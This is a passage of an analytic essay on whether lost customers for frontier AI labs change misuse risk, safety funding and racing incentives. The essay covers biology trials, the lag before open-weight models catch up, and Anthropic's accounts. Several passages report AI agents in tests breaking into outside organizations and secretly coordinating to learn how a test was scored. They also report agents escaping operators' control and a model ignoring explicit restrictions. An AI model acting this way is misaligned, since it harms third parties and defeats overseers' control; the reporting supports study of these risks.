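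Laboratory work also takes practical skill. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published the first randomized trial of AI help in a real laboratory. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 people with minimal experience in biology a set of tasks relevant to producing a virus. About half could use AI models, and the rest could use only the internet. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the core tasks. Joe Torres, a co-author, said that the models often gave quick answers that looked plausible but were wrong.

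Only nine people finished, so the trial's estimate of AI's effect is very uncertain. By a standard calculation, these counts are consistent with AI cutting a novice's chance of finishing by more than three quarters, nearly tripling it, or anything in between. The trial could easily have missed a modest benefit.

A larger problem is that the participants used models from mid-2025. CAISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2 implies that a novice can now download a model with better general ability than any the participants had. The trial also provides little evidence about people with some training, who may be better at noticing a wrong answer and asking again.

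SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) provides more recent evidence on frontier models, though from benchmarks rather than laboratory experiments. SecureBio found that OpenAI's November model was highly capable in biology, but that changes from earlier models were mixed, with no distinct jump in capability.

It is uncertain how much practical help today's models give novices in biology, but customers switching providers adds little biological risk either way. If the models give little help, the choice between them makes little difference. If they give a lot, anyone who wants that help can get it from published weights, and the number of businesses using those weights hardly changes the danger.

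### The protected period

UK AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time for defenders. Once a closed model with safeguards reaches a dangerous level of ability, defenders with access to it can start finding and repairing weaknesses. This protected period lasts until an open-weight model reaches the same level. The timeline below assumes a six-month lag and compares two markets, one in which few customers have left the labs with safeguards and one in which half have.

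| Time | If 10% of customers have left | If 50% of customers have left |
|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | A guarded model crosses the threshold | The same |
| Months 1–5 | Departed customers use models that lack the ability | The same, with more customers |
| Month 6 | An open-weight model crosses the threshold, and anyone can download it | The same |
| Protected period | 6 months | 6 months |

The events of 2026 roughly fit this pattern. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* described it as a step up from previous frontier models. Z.ai planned to publish GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August. If the near-tie on ExploitBench is a fair comparison, the protected period for the skill it tests lasted a little under five months, and Z.ai's two-week delay accounted for about a tenth of that.

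Over the same months, open-weight models rose from a small share of the tokens on Vercel's gateway to more than half. Most of that traffic went to models that lacked Mythos Preview's skill, so it did not give attackers early access to that skill. Z.ai's decision to publish ended the protected period.

If a lag of four to seven months also applied to Astra, an open-weight model would match it between January and April 2027. This is a rough guess, because UK AISI warned that its estimate did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026, and Astra may be harder to match than either.

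The protected period also depends on the closed model's safeguards holding. SecureBio tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with its classifiers switched off and found that it rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening. The versions with full safeguards refused such requests throughout, so the classifiers were compensating for a weakness in the model's own training. After SecureBio reported the weakness, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request.

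Five or six months' warning helps defenders more in software than in biology. A software company can repair a flaw within days of learning about it, though users may take longer to install the repair. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for a web browser into working attacks when the fixes had been published but not yet delivered to users, so defenders may have to deliver repairs faster. But defenders can use open-weight models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after American models refused to help, and Z.ai claims that its models have found more than 2,400 flaws. Protecting a population against a new disease takes much longer than repairing software.

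### If customers pay for the next release

The timeline assumes that the open-weight model arrives in month six however many customers have left, but demand may change that date. A developer with more paying users can spend more on training or raise more from investors. Z.ai's revenue was $105 million in 2025 and had doubled every year since 2022, according to CAISI. If American businesses spend more on Z.ai's models, its next model may be ready sooner, which would shorten the protected period in the market where half the customers have left.

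This is a serious objection, because it means market share can affect catastrophic misuse indirectly. The added risk depends on how many months of protection are lost. If the extra sales cut the lag from six months to five, attackers would get the dangerous ability one month earlier and defenders would lose a sixth of their preparation time. If open access to the ability carried a 1% chance of catastrophe per year (an invented figure), the extra month would add about 0.08 percentage points. Each later threshold could add a similar risk if sales kept speeding up releases.

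An individual business adds very little to an open-weight developer's revenue, and perhaps nothing if it rents the model from a host that pays the developer no fee. Even if sales finance much of these developers' work, they affect misuse risk only by changing when models are released.

A single month could matter much more if defenders would have completed a vital repair in month six, or if a government would have banned the release before it happened. Axios reports that the Trump administration appears to be considering ways to regulate open models as they approach the ability of closed ones. Nobody can recall published weights, so a model released just before such a ban would remain available. In that case, people would have access to it only because of the earlier demand.

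### Dangerous abilities inside ordinary products

Market share could also matter if people who never looked for a dangerous model misused the one they already had. But an ordinary office user is unlikely to start planning a mass-casualty attack because an assistant is compliant. Such attacks need persistence, materials and usually skill, and anyone that determined would probably compare models anyway.

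Some would-be attackers may still use whichever AI service they know. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, then banned the accounts and reported them. Those people used a monitored service even though unmonitored models existed. If the products they used had already moved to a host that keeps few records, no one might have noticed the misuse.

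That is probably the best argument that market share matters directly for catastrophic misuse. Its strength depends on how often the people most able to cause a catastrophe are also careless enough to use a monitored product. Competent attackers seem unlikely to be careless, but the Chinese state group that used Claude Code shows that they will sometimes accept monitoring to get a better model. Attackers have less reason to accept it as open-weight models catch up.

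Hijacking differs because the number of exposed agents depends on what businesses buy. If hijacked, an agent with GLM-5.3's hacking skill running inside a hospital's network could do far more damage than an email assistant could. In Irregular's tests, GLM-5.3 also repeatedly reproduced memorized code after researchers had explicitly forbidden it. Irregular advises organizations to check how reliably a model follows restrictions before giving it more freedom.

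American models are not automatically safer. The Straits Times notes that researchers had found no agent running on a Chinese model that escaped its operators' control, while agents at American companies had done so. A hijacking would probably become catastrophic only if many agents in important places failed at about the same time, which is more likely if they all run the same model.

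## How revenue pays for safety work, and what a loss would remove

When a business leaves Anthropic, Anthropic loses its revenue as well as its requests. Some of that revenue paid for alignment research, which matters even if nobody misuses a model. Anthropic's accounts became public in October 2026, before its stock market listing, and can be used to estimate how much safety work each dollar of customer revenue funds.

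### From a customer's payment to the research budget

Anthropic's revenue was $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026. Running Claude for paying customers cost $2.38 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. After this cost, marketing and resellers' fees, Anthropic had about 66 cents left of each dollar of revenue.

Anthropic's largest expense is compute, the chips and data centers it uses to train and run its models. Compute and infrastructure cost $8.95 billion in the half-year. After subtracting the cost of serving paying customers and up to $0.64 billion for free use of Claude, Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models. This estimate is less certain than the totals because Anthropic runs all its compute as one shared pool and does not disclose how it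 decides the split.

| Where the money went for every $100 of revenue, first half of 2026 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Running Claude for paying customers | $15 |
| Marketing and resellers' fees | $19 |
| Compute for training, research and internal use | $36 |
| Everything else, including most staff costs | $34 |
| Total | $104 |

The "everything else" row is Anthropic's operating costs minus the other three rows. The total exceeds $100 because Anthropic spent more than it earned. Money from investors covered the operating loss of $693 million. In the second quarter alone, Anthropic made an operating profit of close to $1 billion, its first, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*.

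Headlines reported a much larger net loss of $80.7 billion, but most of it involved no cash. Anthropic had borrowed from investors through notes that convert into shares. As the company became more valuable, so did the notes, and accounting rules required Anthropic to record $72.4 billion of that increase as a loss.

Customers have only recently begun to pay for most of Anthropic's research. In the first half of 2025, revenue was $1.16 billion and serving customers cost $1.02 billion. That left $0.14 billion towards at least $1.2 billion of compute for training, research and internal use, and investors paid for the rest. Losing a tenth of its customers then would hardly have changed Anthropic's research budget, as long as investors stayed confident.

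### What Anthropic counts as safety work

In September 2026 Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes that labs regularly report how they allocate compute. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI research and development compute in the week of 13 to 20 July. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) gives alignment, evaluation and interpretability (the study of how a model works internally) as examples of safety work.

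Anthropic calls the estimate conservative. According to Soni's Reuters report, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, the company classified work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally. For example, teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably might make it both safer and more useful. Anthropic also warns that some safety research depends more on people than on compute, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. Someone who spends a month looking for flaws in a plan to control AI systems may use almost no compute.

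The 6% is a share of research compute, so it probably excludes the cost of running misuse classifiers on customers' requests, which is part of the cost of serving customers. Spending on those classifiers falls when customers leave, but there are also fewer requests to check.

Reports agree on the 6% figure but disagree about what 12%, another figure from the same post, measures. Soni and Business Today describe it as safety's share of the compute used for research done by AI itself. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as the share of all research compute that went to research done by AI.

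If safety work used 6% of the $5.93 billion, it cost about $0.36 billion in the half-year, or just over $2 of every $100 that customers paid. This assumes that one week in July was typical of the previous six months, though a large training run could change the percentage from week to week. It also treats the whole $5.93 billion as research, which probably raises the estimate, because some of Anthropic's internal use of Claude is ordinary office work. Leaving out salaries lowers it.

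Anthropic counted the 6% itself, but it plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company and monitor measures like this one.

### Staff, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The cost of safety staff is harder to estimate. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg column (Olson, 2026), suggests that everyone working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. A large jet carries about 350 people. Anthropic's revenue was about $35 billion in the year to September, and Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives a figure of $6.6 million per employee, which implies a staff of roughly 5,300. Even if all 350 people worked for Anthropic, they would be about 7% of its staff.

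If each of those 350 people cost $1 million a year, an invented but plausible figure, they would add $175 million to a half-year's safety spending, bringing the total to about $530 million. The total could be higher if it included engineers who build safeguards or investigate banned accounts.

Outsiders can't repeat this calculation for OpenAI, which has postponed its own listing until next year, or for Google DeepMind, whose costs are included in the accounts of its parent company, Alphabet. They must use cruder measures, such as what each lab publishes. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* draws on 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from DeepMind's publications index. Finke had a Gemini model judge from each title whether the work was about safety.

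By this measure, safety's share rose at OpenAI and rose slightly at DeepMind up to 2025, while Anthropic's fell clearly. But the margins of error for the three labs overlapped or nearly did. One reader pointed out that Finke had omitted a separate Anthropic site where much of its alignment research appears. Another objected that labs rarely publish the work that makes their best models more capable, so a count of publications can't show how a lab divides its effort. Finke calls the link between his measure and the labs' real priorities dubious.

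DeepMind also differs in its funding. Alphabet earns most of its revenue from advertising, so it can easily keep paying DeepMind's safety researchers when a company like Lindy stops using Gemini. But Alphabet's wealth doesn't guarantee them a generous budget. Finke writes that safety researchers he knows at DeepMind seem to have more trouble than others getting resources or permission to publish.

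### A 10% loss under three rules

Pass-through, the share of each lost dollar that comes out of safety spending, depends on what managers cut. They might cut every budget by the same percentage as revenue, protect safety work completely, or cut safety work first.

Suppose Anthropic had earned $1.63 billion (10%) less in the first half of 2026 and, without savings or new investment to use, had to cut spending by the full amount. The table covers only safety compute, estimated at $0.36 billion.

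| Rule | Safety compute lost | Pass-through per dollar of lost revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Protected | $0 | 0 cents |
| Proportional | $36 million | 2.2 cents |
| Cut first | $356 million | 22 cents |

The loss is more than four times the safety compute budget, so under the cut-first rule that whole budget disappears and other departments have to save the remaining $1.27 billion. A 2.2% fall in revenue would be enough to eliminate the safety compute budget. If the loss were smaller, each dollar of lost revenue would reduce safety compute spending by a dollar.

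If managers cut safety in proportion to revenue, including the 350 hypothetical staff raises the loss from $36 million to about $53 million. If they cut safety first, including those staff raises the loss to about $530 million. Managers might also cut safety by a somewhat larger percentage than other work without cutting it first. At twice the percentage by which revenue fell, Anthropic would lose $71 million of safety compute.

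Anthropic would have to save less than the full $1.63 billion, because it pays resellers less when it sells less through them and might need less compute with fewer customers. If those costs fell in line with revenue, the gap would be about $1.1 billion. That is still three times the safety compute budget, so the cut-first rule would still eliminate that budget.

### How cash softens a loss

Anthropic didn't need to cut spending to match lost revenue. At the end of June it had about $132 billion in cash and investments it could quickly turn into cash, according to *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026). *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the amount at $131 billion and notes that Anthropic had raised only about $10 billion more than that in its entire history.

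If revenue had been 10% lower and Anthropic had not cut spending, its operating loss for the half-year would have grown from $0.7 billion to at most $2.3 billion, less than 2% of its reserves. Those reserves earned more than $1 billion in interest over the same six months, nearly three times the estimated cost of safety compute.

The reserves have since grown. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that it had completed its share sale at $83 a share. It received about $91.6 billion from the public offering and another $26 billion from a private sale to seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Adding both to the June figure gives roughly $250 billion, before fees and excluding what Anthropic has earned or spent since June.

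With reserves this large, managers can keep paying for safety research through several bad quarters. They could still cut it if they expected revenue to stay low, because reserves can only delay spending cuts the company would eventually have to consider.

### How fixed commitments sharpen a loss

Most of Anthropic's reserves will probably go on compute that it has already agreed to buy. Estimates of what it has promised vary with what they count:

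| Estimate | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters, September | At least $518 billion | Expected spending over a decade, from an earlier confidential prospectus |
| Muppidi and Hirsch, October | Up to $807 billion | Contracts in the public prospectus, including some that Anthropic can end early |
| Mint, from the amended prospectus | $900.9 billion | Long-term purchase commitments and leases |

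IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* reports that about 80% of the spending in Reuters' estimate is due even if Anthropic doesn't use the capacity, or comes from contracts it cannot cancel. Mint reports that about half of the $900.9 billion is due by the end of 2030, which works out at more than $100 billion a year. Tom's Hardware puts the five largest deals at an average of $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver the capacity.

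Anthropic's revenue is still well below that. Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* gives third-quarter revenue as $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year. At that rate, payments on the five deals would exceed revenue by about $35 billion a year, before Anthropic paid any staff. Losing 10% of revenue would widen the gap to about $42 billion. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* concludes that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup what it has promised to spend.

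Once a lab has used up its cash, it has to absorb a fall in revenue by cutting whatever spending isn't fixed by contract. Suppose a lab earns $100 and spends $80 on contracts it cannot leave and $20 on staff and other flexible costs. If revenue falls by 10%, the lab has to cut $10 from the $20. Even if managers cut every team by the same proportion, safety staff lose half their budget.

Anthropic could cut spending more easily than this hypothetical lab. Tom's Hardware reports that it can end its contract with SpaceXAI on 90 days' notice once initial periods expire in January and March 2027. At full delivery, that contract costs about $3.1 billion a month, or $37 billion a year, which is more than five times what Anthropic would lose if its current revenue fell 10%. Canceling it would protect salaries but leave researchers with less compute.

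Losing a customer may even help safety researchers in the short run if Anthropic can't cancel the compute that served it. The chips that handled the customer's requests become available, and Anthropic has to pay for them anyway. In the 10% example, about $240 million of serving capacity would become free. If Anthropic gave all of it to research and safety work received its usual 6%, safety researchers would gain about $14 million of compute.

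But Anthropic reported that customers wanted more compute than it had. While that remains true, another customer can replace one that leaves, so Anthropic loses little revenue. Ramp saw nearly flat spending in October, which suggests that fewer customers may now be waiting.

### Which rule Anthropic is likely to follow

Recent results suggest that compute spending doesn't follow revenue closely from one quarter to the next. Revenue in the third quarter was about twice the quarterly average for the first half of the year, while compute and infrastructure spending rose from an average of nearly $4.5 billion to about $5 billion. Each extra dollar of revenue came with only about six cents of extra compute spending, though the third-quarter figure is rounded. If research and safety kept their earlier shares, only about a quarter of a cent of that extra dollar went to safety compute.

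If spending responded as weakly to a fall in revenue, a 10% loss would remove about $4 million of safety compute instead of $36 million. The effect would probably grow with time, because Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months before it needs it. A fall in revenue today is more likely to reduce its orders for 2028 than the compute its researchers use this winter.

Anthropic's legal structure also gives managers some freedom to protect safety work. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic must balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic generally elects a majority of the board. The founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, so outside investors would struggle to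 force them to cut safety research.

On the day the shares began trading, chief executive Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would keep investing in safety research and would not bend to business pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He didn't promise a particular amount. In its September post, Anthropic discussed reserving compute for safety work, but only as an example of what a lab could do, EconoTimes reports. Mowshowitz, who read the prospectus closely, thinks it plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also considers the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

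OpenAI made a much more specific promise in July 2023, when it pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years, to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led the new team, called Superalignment. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had been struggling to get compute, and Fortune reported that OpenAI had never provided the promised amount and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests.

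OpenAI's revenue was growing quickly during those ten months, so lost customers can't explain Superalignment's compute shortfall. Other teams wanted the same chips, and a public pledge did not protect Superalignment's share. OpenAI had also promised a percentage of the compute it had in 2023, and that amount would have become a smaller part of the total as the company bought more. If Anthropic ever reserves compute for safety, the choice between a fixed amount and a share of everything it uses will matter a great deal.

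For the next year or two, each dollar of lost revenue will probably reduce Anthropic's safety spending by between zero and 2 cents, the amount under the proportional rule. Anthropic has ample cash, and half a year's safety compute budget would pay for little more than one day of its five largest compute deals at full operation, so cutting that budget would barely help in a financial crisis. Safety staff would be at greater risk if growth stalled for several years and reserves ran low, because salaries are easier to cut than most of the compute contracts.

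### Gifts of shares

Lost revenue can also reduce safety funding through the share price. If investors expect a lab to earn less, its shares are worth less, including any that the lab or its founders have set aside for public purposes. The lab also raises less when it sells new shares. Anthropic initially offered its shares at $70 to $78, then sold them to the public at $83. If it had sold the same number at $74, the middle of the initial range, it would have received $9.9 billion less. That difference would pay for nearly 14 years of safety compute at the estimated 2026 rate.

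Mint reports that Anthropic has issued 846.8 million shares, just under 5% of the company, to a subsidiary with a public benefit purpose. The shares were worth about $63 billion at $74 each and $70 billion at the final price. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz says Amodei cites the gift as one of several costly steps Anthropic has taken. Public benefit can include medicine or education as well as AI safety, so the whole $70 billion can't be counted as safety funding.

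A 10% lower share price would reduce the subsidiary's stake by $7 billion. The proportional cut is only $36 million, but that is lost in a single half-year, whereas the stake would be spent over many years. If the subsidiary spent 5% of its wealth each year and gave a fifth of that to AI safety (both figures are invented), the lower price would reduce AI safety funding by about $35 million every half-year, almost the same as the proportional cut. If all the spending went to AI safety, the loss would be five times as large.

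A 10% loss of revenue could lower Anthropic's share price by more or less than 10%. At $83 a share, investors valued the company at around $1.5 trillion, roughly 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, so they were paying mostly for expected growth. If they took departing customers as a sign that this growth would not come, the price could fall by much more than 10%. But when reports of slower third-quarter growth came out, prediction markets' estimate of Anthropic's value fell by only about 4%, according to Mowshowitz, partly because traders already knew the quarter had been difficult.

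Ordinary market movements can easily hide the effect of lost customers. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and fell later that day to about 18% above the sale price. The fall cut the value of the subsidiary's stake by more than $11 billion, although nothing about Anthropic's customers had changed.

Over time, a rising share price could also increase the number of shares the subsidiary holds, because Anthropic's board can choose to add up to another 2% to the subsidiary's holdings after each further 50% rise. If competition from cheaper models kept the price flat, the subsidiary would miss both these additions and the gains on its existing shares.

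Anthropic's seven founders have also made non-binding pledges to eventually give away 80% of their shares. They can give away or sell up to 98% of their shares before losing their say in the founders' 50.1% vote, so they could keep the pledge without losing control. Each planned to sell about 3.4 million shares in the offering, and the total sold by existing stockholders matches those plans exactly. At $83 a share, each founder received about $280 million. If they gave away 80% of their combined proceeds, charities would receive about $1.6 billion, but the founders have not promised how much would go to AI safety.

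The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has a larger stake. When OpenAI reorganized in October 2025, the foundation received a stake of about 26%, then worth about $130 billion. It promised $25 billion for health research and "AI resilience", which means protecting society from harm that AI could cause. If OpenAI's value fell by 10%, the foundation would lose $13 billion on paper but would still have more than four times the amount it promised. A lower valuation would reduce its safety grants only if it planned to give away most of what it owns.

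A safety funder that depends on one company's success can also lose all its money. The FTX Future Fund, which belonged to the founders of a cryptocurrency exchange, had promised about $160 million to causes that included AI safety. When the exchange collapsed in November 2022, the fund's staff resigned and some recipients never got their money. Fraud caused the collapse, rather than a loss of customers, but the funding still disappeared with the exchange's value.

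### Safety work that labs do not pay for

Governments and charities also pay for safety work, and most of their money doesn't depend on how many customers a lab has. The UK government gave £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became UK AISI. In July 2025 UK AISI and several partners, including Anthropic and Amazon's cloud division, set aside more than £15 million for alignment research by outside groups. The US government pays for CAISI's tests. Open Philanthropy, a large American charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical safety research in February 2025.

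These sums are small next to a lab's compute bill. Anthropic's safety compute costs $0.36 billion per half-year, or about $14 million a week, so Open Philanthropy's $40 million would pay for about three weeks of it. A funder of that size could cover a proportional cut of $36 million, but not the loss of the whole budget. The money would probably fund different work, since university researchers and small nonprofits spend more of their grants on people.

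Some charitable money also depends on the labs' success. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round and also funds many of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants to AI safety groups. If Anthropic's share price fell, he could have less to give while the lab was also looking for savings.

Outside groups also need labs' cooperation for some of the most useful tests, because even if a charity pays the testers, only the lab can give them an unreleased model. SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, depended on early access from OpenAI.

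## What lost revenue does to the pace of development and to rivals

When Anthropic loses revenue, it may cut research that makes its models more capable as well as safety research. If a 10% loss led Anthropic to cut every budget by 10%, safety research would lose about $36 million of compute in half a year, and other research would lose about $557 million. People who think powerful AI is arriving too fast might welcome the cut to other research.

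### How a smaller research budget could lower risk

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models capability and safety research together. It covers the period between the first AI that can do machine learning engineering by itself and the first that outperforms human scientists in every field. In the model, a lab at full speed uses 50% of its compute for capability research, 5% for safety research and the rest for serving customers, and completes the period in 18 months.

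Safety knowledge builds up over time and makes every later model less dangerous, so a slower lab knows more about controlling AI when it reaches each level of capability. However, it also spends longer exposed to the risks of the models it already has. Gan assumes a 75% chance of a catastrophic failure or loss of control if development goes at full speed. The figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and is not an estimate of the real risk.

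Gan doesn't consider a budget cut, but the model's formulas can be applied to one. If all three labs in the model cut capability compute by 10%, the period would last about 18 days longer. The delay is short because research speed rises only with the square root of compute, and compute keeps growing. A 10% cut in safety compute would slow safety learning by about 2.6%. Interpolating between Gan's published results gives the approximate effect on risk:

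| Cut in capability compute | Cut in safety compute | Change in the chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | Down 1.2 percentage points |
| 10% | 10% | Almost none |
| 10% | 20% | Up 1.1 percentage points |

If only one of the three labs made the cuts, each change would be about a third as large.

An equal cut leaves risk almost unchanged because the two effects happen to cancel under Gan's assumption that half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute. If all of it needed dedicated compute, the safety cut would do about twice the damage and the equal cut would raise risk by about 1.1 points. So whether a cut raises or lowers risk depends on how managers divide it and on how much safety research depends on compute, which nobody has measured well.

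Compute that one lab gives up may also go to another. If Anthropic ended its contract with SpaceXAI, for example, SpaceXAI could use the chips to train its own Grok models. Capability research would then continue at a company with a much lower safety grade than Anthropic.

### The argument for staying at the frontier

Anthropic's leaders have long argued that a careful lab does more good at the frontier than behind it. Dario Amodei restated the argument in a reply to the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, which Mowshowitz reprints in full. Amodei describes a "race to the top" in which a lab shows that it can build the technology responsibly, which puts pressure on others to match it. He says he has repeatedly learned that this works far better when the lab is at the frontier.

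There is some evidence that a leading lab's safety policies influence its rivals. In September 2023, Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stronger models to stronger safeguards. Other leading companies then released their own versions, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. A small lab with an outdated model probably would not have had the same influence.

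The frontier argument also concerns research. In 2023, Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described an Anthropic team building a deliberately deceptive version of Claude to test whether standard training would remove the deception. Such an experiment needs a model that is good enough at deceiving people. Outsiders can now run similar experiments on open-weight models far more capable than the Claude of 2023, so a frontier lab's advantage is mainly a head start of several months in studying problems that appear first in the newest models.

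Critics reply that the same strategy speeds up the race that makes those problems urgent. Calvin's complaints include Anthropic's compute deals, worth about $500 billion, and its heavy spending on using AI to speed up its own research. David Hsu of the Wharton School told CBS News, in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan to have AI improve AI, with a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

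Anthropic's income also depends on releasing new models quickly. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of the latest quarter's revenue. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) quotes Anthropic's view that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is inherent to staying at the frontier. A lab that loses customers to cheaper models could respond by releasing its next model sooner, even with a smaller budget.

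The disagreement depends largely on what rivals would do if Anthropic slowed down. If they would still reach the same capabilities at about the same time, Anthropic's revenue adds little to the pace of AI development, and the world would lose the company's safety research and influence in exchange for very little delay. If Anthropic's releases push OpenAI and Google to move faster, some of the revenue it uses to compete does harm. In either case, a small loss of revenue probably matters much less than one large enough to stop Anthropic from building frontier models.

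### Break-ins during tests

Several incidents in 2026 give both sides evidence. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke into Hugging Face. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack, which METR judged was mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored.

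Claude models had done something similar. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic traced the break-ins to misconfigured tests going back to April. One model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Eastern Eye's *Anthropic devoted 80 pages of its IPO filing to warning investors* notes that testers had deliberately removed safeguards. Anthropic told Congress that the misconfiguration explained the incidents better than misaligned goals did, but it later walked back that claim, according to Calvin.

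No customer took part in these break-ins, so switching providers would not have prevented them. The agents were dangerous because they were good at hacking, which supports the critics' worry about the pace of capability research. But better containment and monitoring could have stopped them, and that work costs money.

The break-ins also make it harder to estimate what a dollar of safety spending achieves. Dangerous-capability evaluations count as safety work, but these evaluations put outside organizations at risk. Spending more on tests could therefore add risk if a lab doesn't also spend enough on isolating the agents.

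### How rivalry changes caution

A lab's budget is only one influence on its safety choices. Competition can make it less careful even if it has plenty of money.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's *s* is also the probability that its AI works as intended instead of causing a disaster.

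A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are *n* teams and none knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. The team would have won one time in *n* anyway, and in those cases it now has an extra ε chance of disaster, so the expected cost is ε/*n*. The gain and the cost are equal when:

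> s = μ ÷ (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, teams choose full safety. The table shows the chance of disaster when μ is 1, calculated from this formula and the corresponding one for teams that know everyone's capabilities.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
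| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

AI labs publish benchmark scores, so the last column is probably closer to their situation. There, the leader's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity, capped at 1. With enmity at 1, a leader that is 0.5 ahead takes a 50% risk of disaster. If its lead shrinks to 0.4, the risk rises to 60%.

If the leading lab loses revenue, the runner-up can catch up, which can make the leader less careful. If the runner-up loses the revenue instead, the leader can be more careful. Both conclusions rest on a very simple model that has one winner and no budgets, and in which teams can get ahead only by taking risks.

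Gan adds a prize for commercial leadership, which a lab is more likely to win by arriving early. Each lab gets the full benefit of its speed but counts only its share of the danger it creates for everyone. Safety spending stays at 5% of compute in every case below.

| Case | Compute used for capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two labs race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
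| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs race for a smaller prize | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| A common rule limits all three labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

In the smaller-prize case, the prize is a quarter of the industry's final value instead of half. Cheap AI models could also shrink the prize by leaving less profit for whichever lab leads. A lab might then see less reason to hurry, even if its current budget didn't change. But in the model, the race speeds up if sales help a Chinese developer become a fourth frontier lab.

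Gan also finds that if every lab published its capability findings immediately, labs would slow to the pace of the common rule because no lab could get ahead. Chinese open-weight releases fall well short of this because they come months after the closed models they match, and the American labs keep most of their findings private.

These numbers depend heavily on Gan's assumptions. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that three racing labs would use exactly 50% of their compute for capability research. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule reduces the risk by 21 percentage points instead of 69. In the model, customer revenue doesn't affect the labs' goals or how much compute they have, so it can't show what happens to a lab's budget when customers leave.

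The effect of lost revenue may depend as much on which lab loses it as on how much it loses. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) model developers that buy compute and divide their effort between performance and safety. They call a developer safety-conscious if it believes safety is hard to achieve. In their model, subsidizing a developer typically makes the whole field safer if that developer is much more safety-conscious than its competitors, but often makes the field less safe if it is only somewhat more so.

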